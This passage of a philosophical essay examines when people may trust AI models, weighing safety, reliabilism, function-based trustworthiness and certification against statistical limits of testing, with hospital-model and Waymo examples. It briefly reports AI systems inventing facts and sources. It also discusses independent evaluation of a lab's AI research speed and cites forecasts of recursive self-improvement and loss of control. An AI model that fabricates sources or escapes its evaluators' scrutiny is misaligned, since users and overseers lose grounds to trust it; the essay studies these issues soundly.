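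The lottery is harder to explain in this way. Suppose a ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, and the newspaper wrongly reports one result in 100,000. Someone who relies on the newspaper will be wrong 100 times as often as someone who relies on the odds, yet only the newspaper reader seems to know that the ticket has lost. Selling more tickets would make the belief based on the odds more reliable, but it would not turn that belief into knowledge.

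It doesn't follow that people should rely only on safe sources. Pritchard says a ticket holder would be appalled if someone tore up the ticket merely because of the odds, since that person did not know it was a loser. A simpler explanation is that tearing up the ticket gains nothing and might throw away a fortune, when checking the result would take a minute. If someone had to stake their life on either the odds or the newspaper, they should choose the odds. The lottery example supports Pritchard's claim about knowledge better than his claim about trust.

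Safety is still a useful idea for the hospital because it separates two models with the same test score. When Model B correctly flags a patient from one of the old clinics, it could easily have been wrong, because it would have missed the same patient if she had gone to the new clinic. Model A would have flagged her at either clinic.

### Whether generative AI could easily be wrong

The third step of the argument is that real systems show what Pritchard, adopting Johan Fredrikzon's term, calls "epistemic indifference". His main evidence is that they sometimes invent facts and sources, mistakes usually called hallucinations. When a user objects, he says, the system usually withdraws the claim at once, so it does not seem to have been either confused or trying to deceive. Training has made true answers the default, but only because they resemble what an expert would say, and a false answer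 can resemble that too.

The quick retractions are ambiguous evidence, because a system might withdraw its false answers when users dispute them but keep its true ones, and such a system would not be wholly indifferent to truth. Pritchard also says that a system may describe one picture correctly and get another wrong although the two look identical to a person. This example supports his argument better, since a tiny change turns a right answer into a wrong one. But he cites work from 2019, and if an attacker has to search for the change, it may not be one that could easily happen by chance.

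More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models. It asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and a model may decline to answer. The company calculates a "hallucination rate" as follows:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula excludes the questions a model answers correctly, so the rate measures how often the model is wrong on the rest. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 12. Its rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%, although it got only 18% of all the questions wrong.

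In autumn 2026 the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at particular effort settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest, at its maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still answer most questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the scoring that Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced with the benchmark, a model gains a point for each correct answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining. Fable 5.2 had a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, measured as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. A low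 rate is also possible with few correct answers, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

Users may care more about how many of the answers they receive are correct. For Fable 5.2 the figure is about 87%, or 79 out of 91. A model that answered only 60% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 4% would do better by this measure, because about 97% of its answers would be right. (These questions are harder than most that people ask. The company removed the ones that had become too easy to tell models apart.)

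The wide range suggests that indifference to truth is not a fixed feature of generative AI. The rate can also change quickly. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Pritchard allows that developers might one day make AI a safe source of information, but his claim about the current generation seems too general when models differ this much.

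Even a rate of 4% would not prove that a model's answers are safe. The model might decline to answer nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, and still give correct answers that would have been false if the user had worded the question differently. Testing for this would require asking each question many times in different words and checking how often the answer changed. Rabanser and colleagues come closer to this test by running agents repeatedly on the same tasks. They found that agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail on another, which supports Pritchard better than the hallucination rates do.

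### From safety to explanation

Pritchard says people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they independently check its claims, for instance by looking up a source it cites. He does not ask for explanations, and being able to explain a result does not make it safe. The newspaper reader's belief is safe because the paper checks its lottery results, even if she has no idea how.

Pritchard's argument therefore needs another premise to show that trust requires knowing why a model succeeds. A modest version of this premise, that an explanation is evidence of safety, is plausible. If a doctor learns that Model A responds only to signs of disease, she can predict that a new clinic's marker will make no difference. But an explanation would be necessary only if nothing else provided good evidence of safety, and experiments like painting out the marker also provide it.

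An explanation has one advantage over such experiments, which test only the changes someone thought of making. If an engineer could show that nothing in the corner of the image ever affects Model A's score, that would rule out an effect from any marker placed there, including markers no clinic has invented yet. This is a good reason to look for explanations of models that will be used on unfamiliar cases, provided the explanations are faithful, but it doesn't show that people need them for every model.

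### Decisions that need moral justification

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, agree with reliabilists about belief. They describe an expert bird-watcher and a novice who both correctly identify a bird as a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified. The expert could not say exactly how she recognised the bird, and Smart and colleagues think a well-trained bird-classifying network is in much the same position. They conclude that it is probably a mistake to demand explanations in order to justify believing a model's outputs.

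They do warn that a process is reliable only within limits. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, a cue that machine learning researchers would call a shortcut. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies also land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Smart and colleagues' main objection to reliabilism is moral. COMPAS is an algorithm that scores how likely prisoners are to commit another crime after release, or more precisely, to be arrested again. Officials use the score when deciding whether to release someone. Even if such scores were accurate on average, a prisoner could not argue with the model or tell it about circumstances it had not allowed for. The score also comes from statistics about groups, so it might show that 60% of people with similar records were arrested again, but not why this particular person would be.

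According to Smart and colleagues, a decision with serious consequences for someone is morally justified only if people can contest it and someone is accountable for it, and reliability provides neither. They propose surrounding the model with a "wrapper" of human procedures that let people challenge its output and hold its designers and users responsible. Not every model seems to need this, though they point out that even content recommendations could reveal a person's sexual orientation in a country that persecutes people for it.

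A prisoner could correct a false entry in her criminal record without understanding the model, so Smart and colleagues are only partly right that its opacity prevents her from contesting its inputs. But she would not know which entries mattered most, and might use her appeal to dispute one that had hardly affected her score. Transparency doesn't guarantee a fair hearing, because a court could score prisoners with a simple checklist that adds points for youth and past arrests, show it to all of them, and still refuse to listen to their objections.

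### How reliabilists can reply

A reliabilist might first answer Duede by distinguishing the belief that a model's output is true from the belief that the model is reliable. Durán (2025) holds that a reliable algorithm is enough to justify believing its output, but Duede is asking about the belief that the model is reliable. This reply is correct but doesn't much help a hospital, which has to decide whether a model is reliable before using it.

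A better reply is that computational reliabilism never relied on test scores alone. Reliabilists could add the experiments that Duede recommends to Durán's indicators of reliability. They can also point to Duede's own example of the telescope, since astronomers learned the limits of their lenses by trying them out, long before they had an adequate theory of optics. Duede can still argue that the astronomers' tests carried over to new cases because the laws of optics stayed the same. Reliabilists need some comparable reason to think that a model's record will carry over.

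Reliabilists can answer Pritchard by measuring reliability over a wider range of cases. One option the philosopher Stefan Buijsman considers, in examining this question using machine learning, is to count what happens in other possible worlds as well as in the actual one. Suppose the hospital counted how Model B would have done if its patients had gone to other clinics. The model's reliability would then fall well below 98%, and the reliabilist would have a reason to reject it without mentioning safety. Pritchard notes that some philosophers think reliability can entail safety on readings like this, though he doubts it.

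The lottery would still be a problem, because someone who relies on the odds is right in nearly every possible draw. The reliabilist can accept that Pritchard may be right about knowledge but deny that people need knowledge to act. Doctors seldom know that a treatment will work. They prescribe it because it probably will and the alternatives are worse.

Reliabilists can agree with most of what Smart and colleagues say, because reliabilism is a theory of when to believe something, not of how to treat people fairly. Durán and Jongsma separate believing a result from acting on it. A court could be justified in believing a risk score and still be wrong to keep someone in prison without a hearing. It could also combine an opaque model with a good appeals process, which might well be fairer than a transparent rule with no appeal.

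But the judge who hears the appeal has to decide how to use the score. Suppose the prisoner says she has a steady job waiting. If her score already reflects the job, a judge who lowers the score because of it will count the job twice. If it doesn't, a judge who leaves the score alone will not count the job at all. The judge could learn from a list of the model's inputs whether employment was among them, but not how much it had changed her score.

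## The view that trust belongs to people and institutions

If COMPAS gives a prisoner a badly mistaken score, she can blame the court that used the algorithm and the company that sold it, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by the algorithm itself. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that people can rely on machines but can trust only other people, and perhaps the institutions they run.

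### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier argued in 1986 that reliance can end in disappointment, but only trust can end in betrayal. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) explains that, for Baier, a reliable person keeps her commitments, while a trustworthy person keeps them out of goodwill towards whoever trusts her. Karen Jones later put more weight on how a person responds to trust. For Jones, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her to do. A nurse who stays late because a patient needs her meets this condition, but one who stays late every evening because her bus is late does not, even though the patient could rely on her just as much.

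Katherine Hawley explains trustworthiness without appealing to motives. On her account, trustworthy people avoid unfulfilled commitments by taking care over what they commit to and by doing what they said they would. She imagines a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others may come to rely on this and feel disappointed when he brings none, but he has not betrayed them, because he never committed to feeding them. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, explain the case by separating two kinds of expectation. The colleagues can predict more sandwiches from his long record of bringing them, but they would be entitled to complain only if he had an obligation to bring them.

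A test record supports the first kind of expectation. The hospital's 98% test result is a reason to predict that Model B will be right about most patients from the old clinics, but it doesn't show that anyone owes those patients anything.

Mark Ryan applied these ideas to AI in 2020. According to Alvarado's *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, Ryan considers three accounts of trust. The affective account defines trust as confidence in someone's goodwill, and the normative account defines it as an expectation that they will do the right thing. Ryan finds that AI meets neither definition. The rational account defines trust as the outcome of something like a cost-benefit calculation. AI meets that definition, but Ryan says it describes only reliance, so people can rely on AI but not trust it. Alvarado does allow trust in AI, but only as a source of information, and leaves open whether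 any AI deserves it.

Ryan's conclusion is compatible with relying heavily on Model A. It mainly means that a patient looking for someone who owes her something should look to the hospital or the model's makers. But it also implies that people misuse the word "trust" in ordinary speech. Kelp and Simion point out that people say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that hasn't passed a safety test in years.

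### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that machines have functions and so can have obligations in a thin sense. A heart that beats too slowly to pump enough blood is not working as it should, even though it has no ill will. Similarly, an AI system is more trustworthy for a task the more strongly it is disposed to do what its function requires.

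A function can come from the designers' intentions or from history. A knife has the function of cutting because its maker meant it to cut, and also because knives have cut things in the past, which is why people still make them. Simion and Kelp call a function that comes from history an etiological function, and they hold that it takes priority when it conflicts with the design. Suppose a company designs a cancer-detecting system that can't recognise the simplest tumours. One might extend Hawley's account by saying that an AI's design sets its commitments, and this system would then have broken none, because it does everything it was designed to do. Simion and Kelp say it is still less trustworthy than a rival that finds those tumours, because finding tumours is what keeps systems of this kind in use.

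They also use a system's function to decide when it should be explainable. To improve their credit scores, people need to know why a lender rejected them, so a credit-scoring system should probably give reasons. A diagnostic system may not need to explain much to patients, who would understand little of it. This leaves out the doctor, who has more use for an explanation when deciding whether to overrule a diagnosis.

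Two commentators, J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup, object that the account is too permissive. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching. It might do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and it would then seem as trustworthy as a system can be. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be fully trustworthy at keeping people watching, but say it would not be trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, since that is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the boss's orders to kill and is a trustworthy gang member despite being a terrible person. Moral norms, they say, bear on whether people should use or change the recommender, but not on how trustworthy it is.

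This reply is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask whether to trust something. If a viewer is wondering whether to believe a recommended video, learning that the system is very good at holding her attention does not help her.

The account is also hard to apply to Model B. Kelp and Simion hold that a system ought to fulfil its function in normal conditions, so a car's GPS that nobody installs has not failed in any obligation. It is unclear whether scans from an unfamiliar clinic count as normal conditions. If they do, Model B was untrustworthy from the start; otherwise, it has no obligation to work on those scans. The hospital and the supplier could settle this by agreeing which clinics the model must work for, but then the obligation that matters most to patients belongs to the supplier.

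### Who has to understand the instrument

Science has a similar division of responsibility. Researchers constantly accept results they cannot check, and Koskinen argues that this requires trust in the moral sense, because a colleague could be careless, invent data or steal ideas. Peer review and good records reduce the risk, but they work only if the reviewers and record-keepers are honest. Trust in instruments also depends on trust in people. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who can't explain her microscope can use it because someone else understands it and will answer for it.

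Koskinen argues that nobody can play that part with a deep neural network. Accuracy is not the only concern, because sorting data can also involve value judgements, such as whether to count a doubtful scan as a sign of disease. A scientist who leaves thousands of these judgements to a model may not be able to explain any of them. Koskinen also considers treating the scientist and the model as a single agent for which the scientist takes responsibility. That might work if the scientist could notice the model's mistakes. She would probably notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but not if it made a subtler mistake.

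Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either understanding everything relevant that happens inside it, or designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Opacity rules out only the first. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so if trust required that kind of understanding, nobody could trust a scientist. Peters adds that parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although a child's brain is more complex than any existing AI. If responsibility required full understanding, developers could escape it by pointing out how opaque their models are.

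In a rejoinder that Peters quotes, Koskinen says developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool even if they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it. This is a good answer to the example of the child. Parents who pay for a neighbour's broken window have accepted liability, but they could not have assured the neighbour beforehand that the window was safe, and scientists need that sort of assurance about their instruments.

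Peters gives a better example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to protein plaques in one region and cites her training on thousands of scans and her excellent record. Her colleagues accept this, even though other features of the scan may have influenced her without her knowing. Software can also mark the regions that affected a model's output and report the model's training and accuracy. Developers can then mask those regions to see whether the model performs worse.

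But the radiologist's colleagues can look at the plaques and judge whether they support the diagnosis, regardless of how she reached it. Koskinen similarly says that the justification of a scientific claim doesn't depend on the thinking that produced it. If a model marks a patch of scan in which no expert can see anything unusual, the experts again have to rely on the model's record.

By the end of the exchange, Peters and Koskinen are closer than they first seemed. Peters does not think reliability is enough, and asks developers for explanations that are "sufficiently faithful", with the standard depending on the stakes. That is more than Ortmann asks for, who is content with compelling tests by trustworthy testers. Peters also thinks trust and responsibility come in degrees, so the remaining disagreement with Koskinen is largely about how much somebody has to know.

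### The person and the machine together

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think computational reliabilism has neglected the people who use the computer. Their example comes from KIARA, a research project developing a robot to help emergency crews with hazards such as dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material. An operator steers the robot remotely while its software recognises objects and maps the radiation. Hundreds of people may have written parts of that software. How can a police officer investigating a suspected bomb laboratory be reasonably sure that it works?

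Durán and Formanek attributed reliability to the computation. Schmidt and Blatt reply that a computation does not produce a belief by itself, because a person has to read and interpret the output. The process that needs to be reliable therefore includes that person. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may conclude that there is certainly a door. A developer knows that the number is only the software's confidence score and will be more careful. The same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

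Users of the radiation map need to know its limits. Its developers designed it for radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead in a laboratory where the contamination takes another form. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays, which then don't appear on the map. Suppose the map shows 100 rooms as safe, but 10 of them contain contamination it cannot detect. An officer who believes every reading will be right 90% of the time. A trained officer might recognise that the map doesn't work in eight of the ten contaminated rooms, and suspend judgement about them. She would then form 92 beliefs, and 90 of them, or about 98%, would be true. Training would have made the process more reliable without any change to the robot.

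The hospital would therefore need both the supplier's accuracy figure and a measure of how often its own doctors reach the right conclusion when they use the model.

Schmidt and Blatt's second revision concerns how reliable a process must be, a question Durán and Formanek left open. They borrow a well-known example from philosophy. A woman drives to her bank on a Friday to deposit a cheque, sees a long queue, and decides to come back on Saturday because she remembers the bank opens then. If little depends on the cheque, most people would say she knows the bank will be open. If a missed deposit would be disastrous, she doesn't seem to know until she has checked the hours. Philosophers call this effect pragmatic encroachment. If this effect is real, the success rate a process needs to count as reliable rises with the moral stakes. Missed dangers and false alarms may also need separate limits,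 as may errors affecting different social groups. Schmidt and Blatt add that when more depends on a system, people need to give more thorough reasons for thinking it reliable.

They do not offer a formula for the required rate, but decision theory supplies a simple one. Let p be the probability that a room is safe when the map shows it as safe, H the harm of entering a contaminated room and D the cost of staying out of a safe one. Entering is the better choice if:

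p > H / (H + D)

If entering a contaminated room is 999 times as bad as a needless delay, p must exceed 99.9%, but if it is only nine times as bad, p need only exceed 90%.

Some philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment and say that the stakes affect what the woman should do but not what she knows. They can still accept this formula, because it is a rule about when to act. An officer deciding whether to enter the room therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute about knowledge.

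The third revision concerns people who can't judge a system for themselves, including most users, the people a system affects and, usually, the robot's operator. Schmidt and Blatt think these people need certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards under the scrutiny of other experts. Developers would have to give a certifier a "construction model" that describes the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems the developers expect in use and what they have done about them. Certifiers would also check that users' training covers the system's limits, and might run something like a clinical trial. Computational reliabilism was meant to avoid demands for transparency, but this version still requires some.

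A construction model works well for the radiation map, because its developers know about the gamma rays. Model B's developers did not know about the marker, so they could not have listed it. The document might still have helped if it had named the clinics that supplied the scans, since a careful certifier could then have asked for scans from other clinics.

### When the evaluator's evidence is secret

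According to Schmidt and Blatt, people in liberal democracies are usually justified in trusting certifiers, partly because free speech allows others to expose misconduct. But outsiders can criticise a certifier's reasoning only if they can see enough of it. This was a problem in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR was not certifying a product, but its readers depended on it much as users depend on a certifier.

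Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on things like benchmarks and computing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

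Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White replied for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the company could not hand over the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

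There are good reasons to take METR's word seriously. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work and relied on the company for access. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

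METR's access also revealed information that outsiders could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

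Someone outside both organisations has good grounds for believing that Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR's main estimate was that scores on the company's version of a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, all above 1. An outsider has less reason to settle on a factor of 2, particularly as the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The 80% figure deserves the least confidence, because METR offered it as a guess. Anthropic's agreement adds only a little support, since METR was working from Anthropic's data.

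METR's conclusions also don't justify every forecast that people might build on them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, possibly less than a year away. METR's estimate concerns recent progress on well-specified tasks, so that forecast needs further evidence.

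Even an honest evaluator can misread evidence, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Few people outside METR and Anthropic can check METR's interpretation the way mathematicians can check a published proof. Evaluators also lack well-established standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how people might lose control of AI is so new that companies rarely make standardised claims for an evaluator to verify.

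Another evaluator with the same access could interpret the evidence independently without publishing it. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If one of them repeated METR's study and reached a similar estimate, outsiders would have a better reason to believe it, though both estimates could still be wrong if the company's data were wrong.

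## How much testing can show when failures are rare or cases are missing

Even an evaluator with full access and nothing to keep secret could run only a limited number of tests. If failures are rare, a long run of successes may not show that they are rare enough. And if the tests leave out some kind of case, running more of the same tests won't show how the system handles it.

### The rule of three

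Suppose a model has passed n tests without failing. Assume that the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chance of another, and that the model fails each test with the same unknown probability p. The chance of passing all n tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would give such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they keep satisfies:

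(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if Model A had read 10,000 scans without a mistake, the hospital could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 3 in 10,000. To lower that limit to one in a million, the hospital would need about three million scans without a mistake. A single mistake would raise the number of scans needed to about 4.7 million.

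The rule does not give the probability that the model will keep working. That calculation needs a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is then:

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. When m equals n, the answer is about one half, so a model that has read 10,000 scans perfectly has roughly an even chance of reading another 10,000 perfectly. Its chance of reading the next million perfectly is about 1%.

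A uniform prior is a strange choice for a carefully built system, because it assigns only a one-in-a-million probability to the failure rate being below one in a million. Someone with good reasons to expect a lower failure rate can use a more optimistic prior, but the added optimism then comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

### Software that lives depend on

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out what this means for software in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

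They counted hours of operation instead of separate trials. With a flat prior on the hourly failure rate, a program that has run for time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the program must first run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior was unrealistic, so they also considered an engineer with some faith in how the software was developed. The engineer can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the engineer has to believe the chance is 46% before testing, and 1,000 hours without a failure raise it to 50%.

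Finding and fixing faults runs into the same difficulty. In data from one command and control system, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Testing tends to expose first the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

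In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that it would take over a million years on average to see one failure when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Engineers often get very reliable hardware by combining less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli asked whether the same would work for software if three teams wrote separate versions and the system used the majority's answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same problems hard. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often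 than they would have if their failures were independent.

Even a long test may not reveal that versions fail together more often than independent ones would. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but the real rate might be once in ten million. In either case, a century of testing would have a more than 90% chance of showing no joint failure, even though joint failures are a thousand times as frequent in the second case.

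These results apply less directly to a model that reads scans. Butler and Finelli's enormous figures are for systems that receive many inputs a second and are tested in real time. They calculated that testing a system that receives one input a day, but can process each test in a tenth of a second, would take only about 1.3 years. A computer could run Model A on three million old scans fairly quickly, but the hospital would struggle to get that many scans and find out what was wrong with each patient.

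In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still stood by their argument after 20 years. But they said they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same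 fleet. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving death or serious injury, and 82% fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Those percentages correspond to about 3 serious crashes instead of about 58, and about 180 injury crashes instead of over 1,000.

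Chance can't explain a difference this large. The 95% interval for a count of 3 reaches up to about 9, and even at that upper limit serious crashes would be down by roughly 85%, provided the estimate for human drivers is sound. RAND's method also implied that injuries would be much easier to study than deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would have been enough.

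The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, reached a similar conclusion from older data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

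Empty cars are unlikely to explain much of Waymo's reduction in injuries. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, which leaves fewer people to hurt in a crash. But Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and its airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

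The record does not yet establish that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to tell. Its mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure assumed no deaths at all, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* mentions a motorcyclist who died after running into the back of a turning Waymo. RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. Even if this had been the only one, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is still above the human figure. (The comparison is rough, because RAND's figure covers every kind of road in the country.)

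RAND also asked whether developers could prove their cars safe before letting the public use them. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, so people took the risk before that evidence was available.

### Kinds of case the tests left out

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in a few cities with little or no snow. The company has also driven on freeways, but not enough miles for a comparison. Another 271 million miles on the same streets would not show how well the cars drive in snow.

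Suppose a fraction q of the cases a model will meet are of a kind that nobody has tested, and its error rate on the tested kinds is e. It might get all of the untested cases right or all of them wrong, so its overall error rate lies between these limits:

(1 − q)e and (1 − q)e + q

If e is 1% and q is 5%, the model's overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. More tests of the tested kinds would measure e more precisely, but the range would still be five percentage points wide. Even if the model never made a mistake on those kinds, its overall error rate could be anything from 0% to 5%.

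Suppose 5% of the hospital's high-risk patients come from the new clinic. Model B misses all of them, so its rate of missed patients is at the top of the range, while Model A's is near the bottom. Both models have the same range because they tied on every test. The range also describes an average across all high-risk patients. For a patient from the new clinic, the chance of being missed could be anything from 0% to 100%.

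The hospital can count its patients from the new clinic, but it cannot estimate q for a kind of case that nobody has recognised as different. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A test limited to the conditions Waymo intended for the car would have left out this situation.

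### Narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is to test some of the missing cases. If the hospital picks 60 scans at random from the new clinic and the model reads them all correctly, the rule of three puts its error rate on such scans below about 5%. Those scans make up 5% of the total, so they can add at most 0.25 percentage points to the overall error rate. The top of the range drops from 5.95% to about 1.2%. A million more scans from the old clinics could not have lowered it that far. To get the same 5% bound on how often the model misses high-risk patients, the hospital would need 60 such patients, and if only one in ten patients is at high risk, it would have to follow about 600.

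Some missing cases are too rare or too dangerous to collect this way. Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing ordinary driving with accelerated tests, simulators, mathematical models and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec. How much these methods narrow the range depends on how well they represent the missing cases.

Stress tests expose a system to harsher conditions than it should meet in use. If a bridge holds 100 tonnes, engineers can be confident that it will hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this inference depends on the bridge responding smoothly to changes in load, and software often doesn't respond smoothly to changes in its input. A model might read a very blurred scan correctly and fail on a sharp one with a different marker in the corner. Passing a stress test is therefore weak evidence about other cases, unless there is reason to think they are easier for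 the model. Failing one can be very informative, as when Model B stops flagging patients once an engineer paints out the marker.

Simulation can supply cases that would be unethical to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause. But those crashes will include few of the mistakes peculiar to driverless cars, such as stopping in a freeway lane because the software has reached the edge of the area it can handle.

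Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, but had shifted the doubt to whether the simulator is accurate and whether answers are judged correctly. To be cautious about such doubts, they had earlier suggested assuming that the system fails whenever the assumption behind the test is false. If there is a 1% chance that a driving simulator misrepresents the road in some way that matters, no number of simulated miles without a failure can bring this cautious estimate of the chance of failure below 1%.

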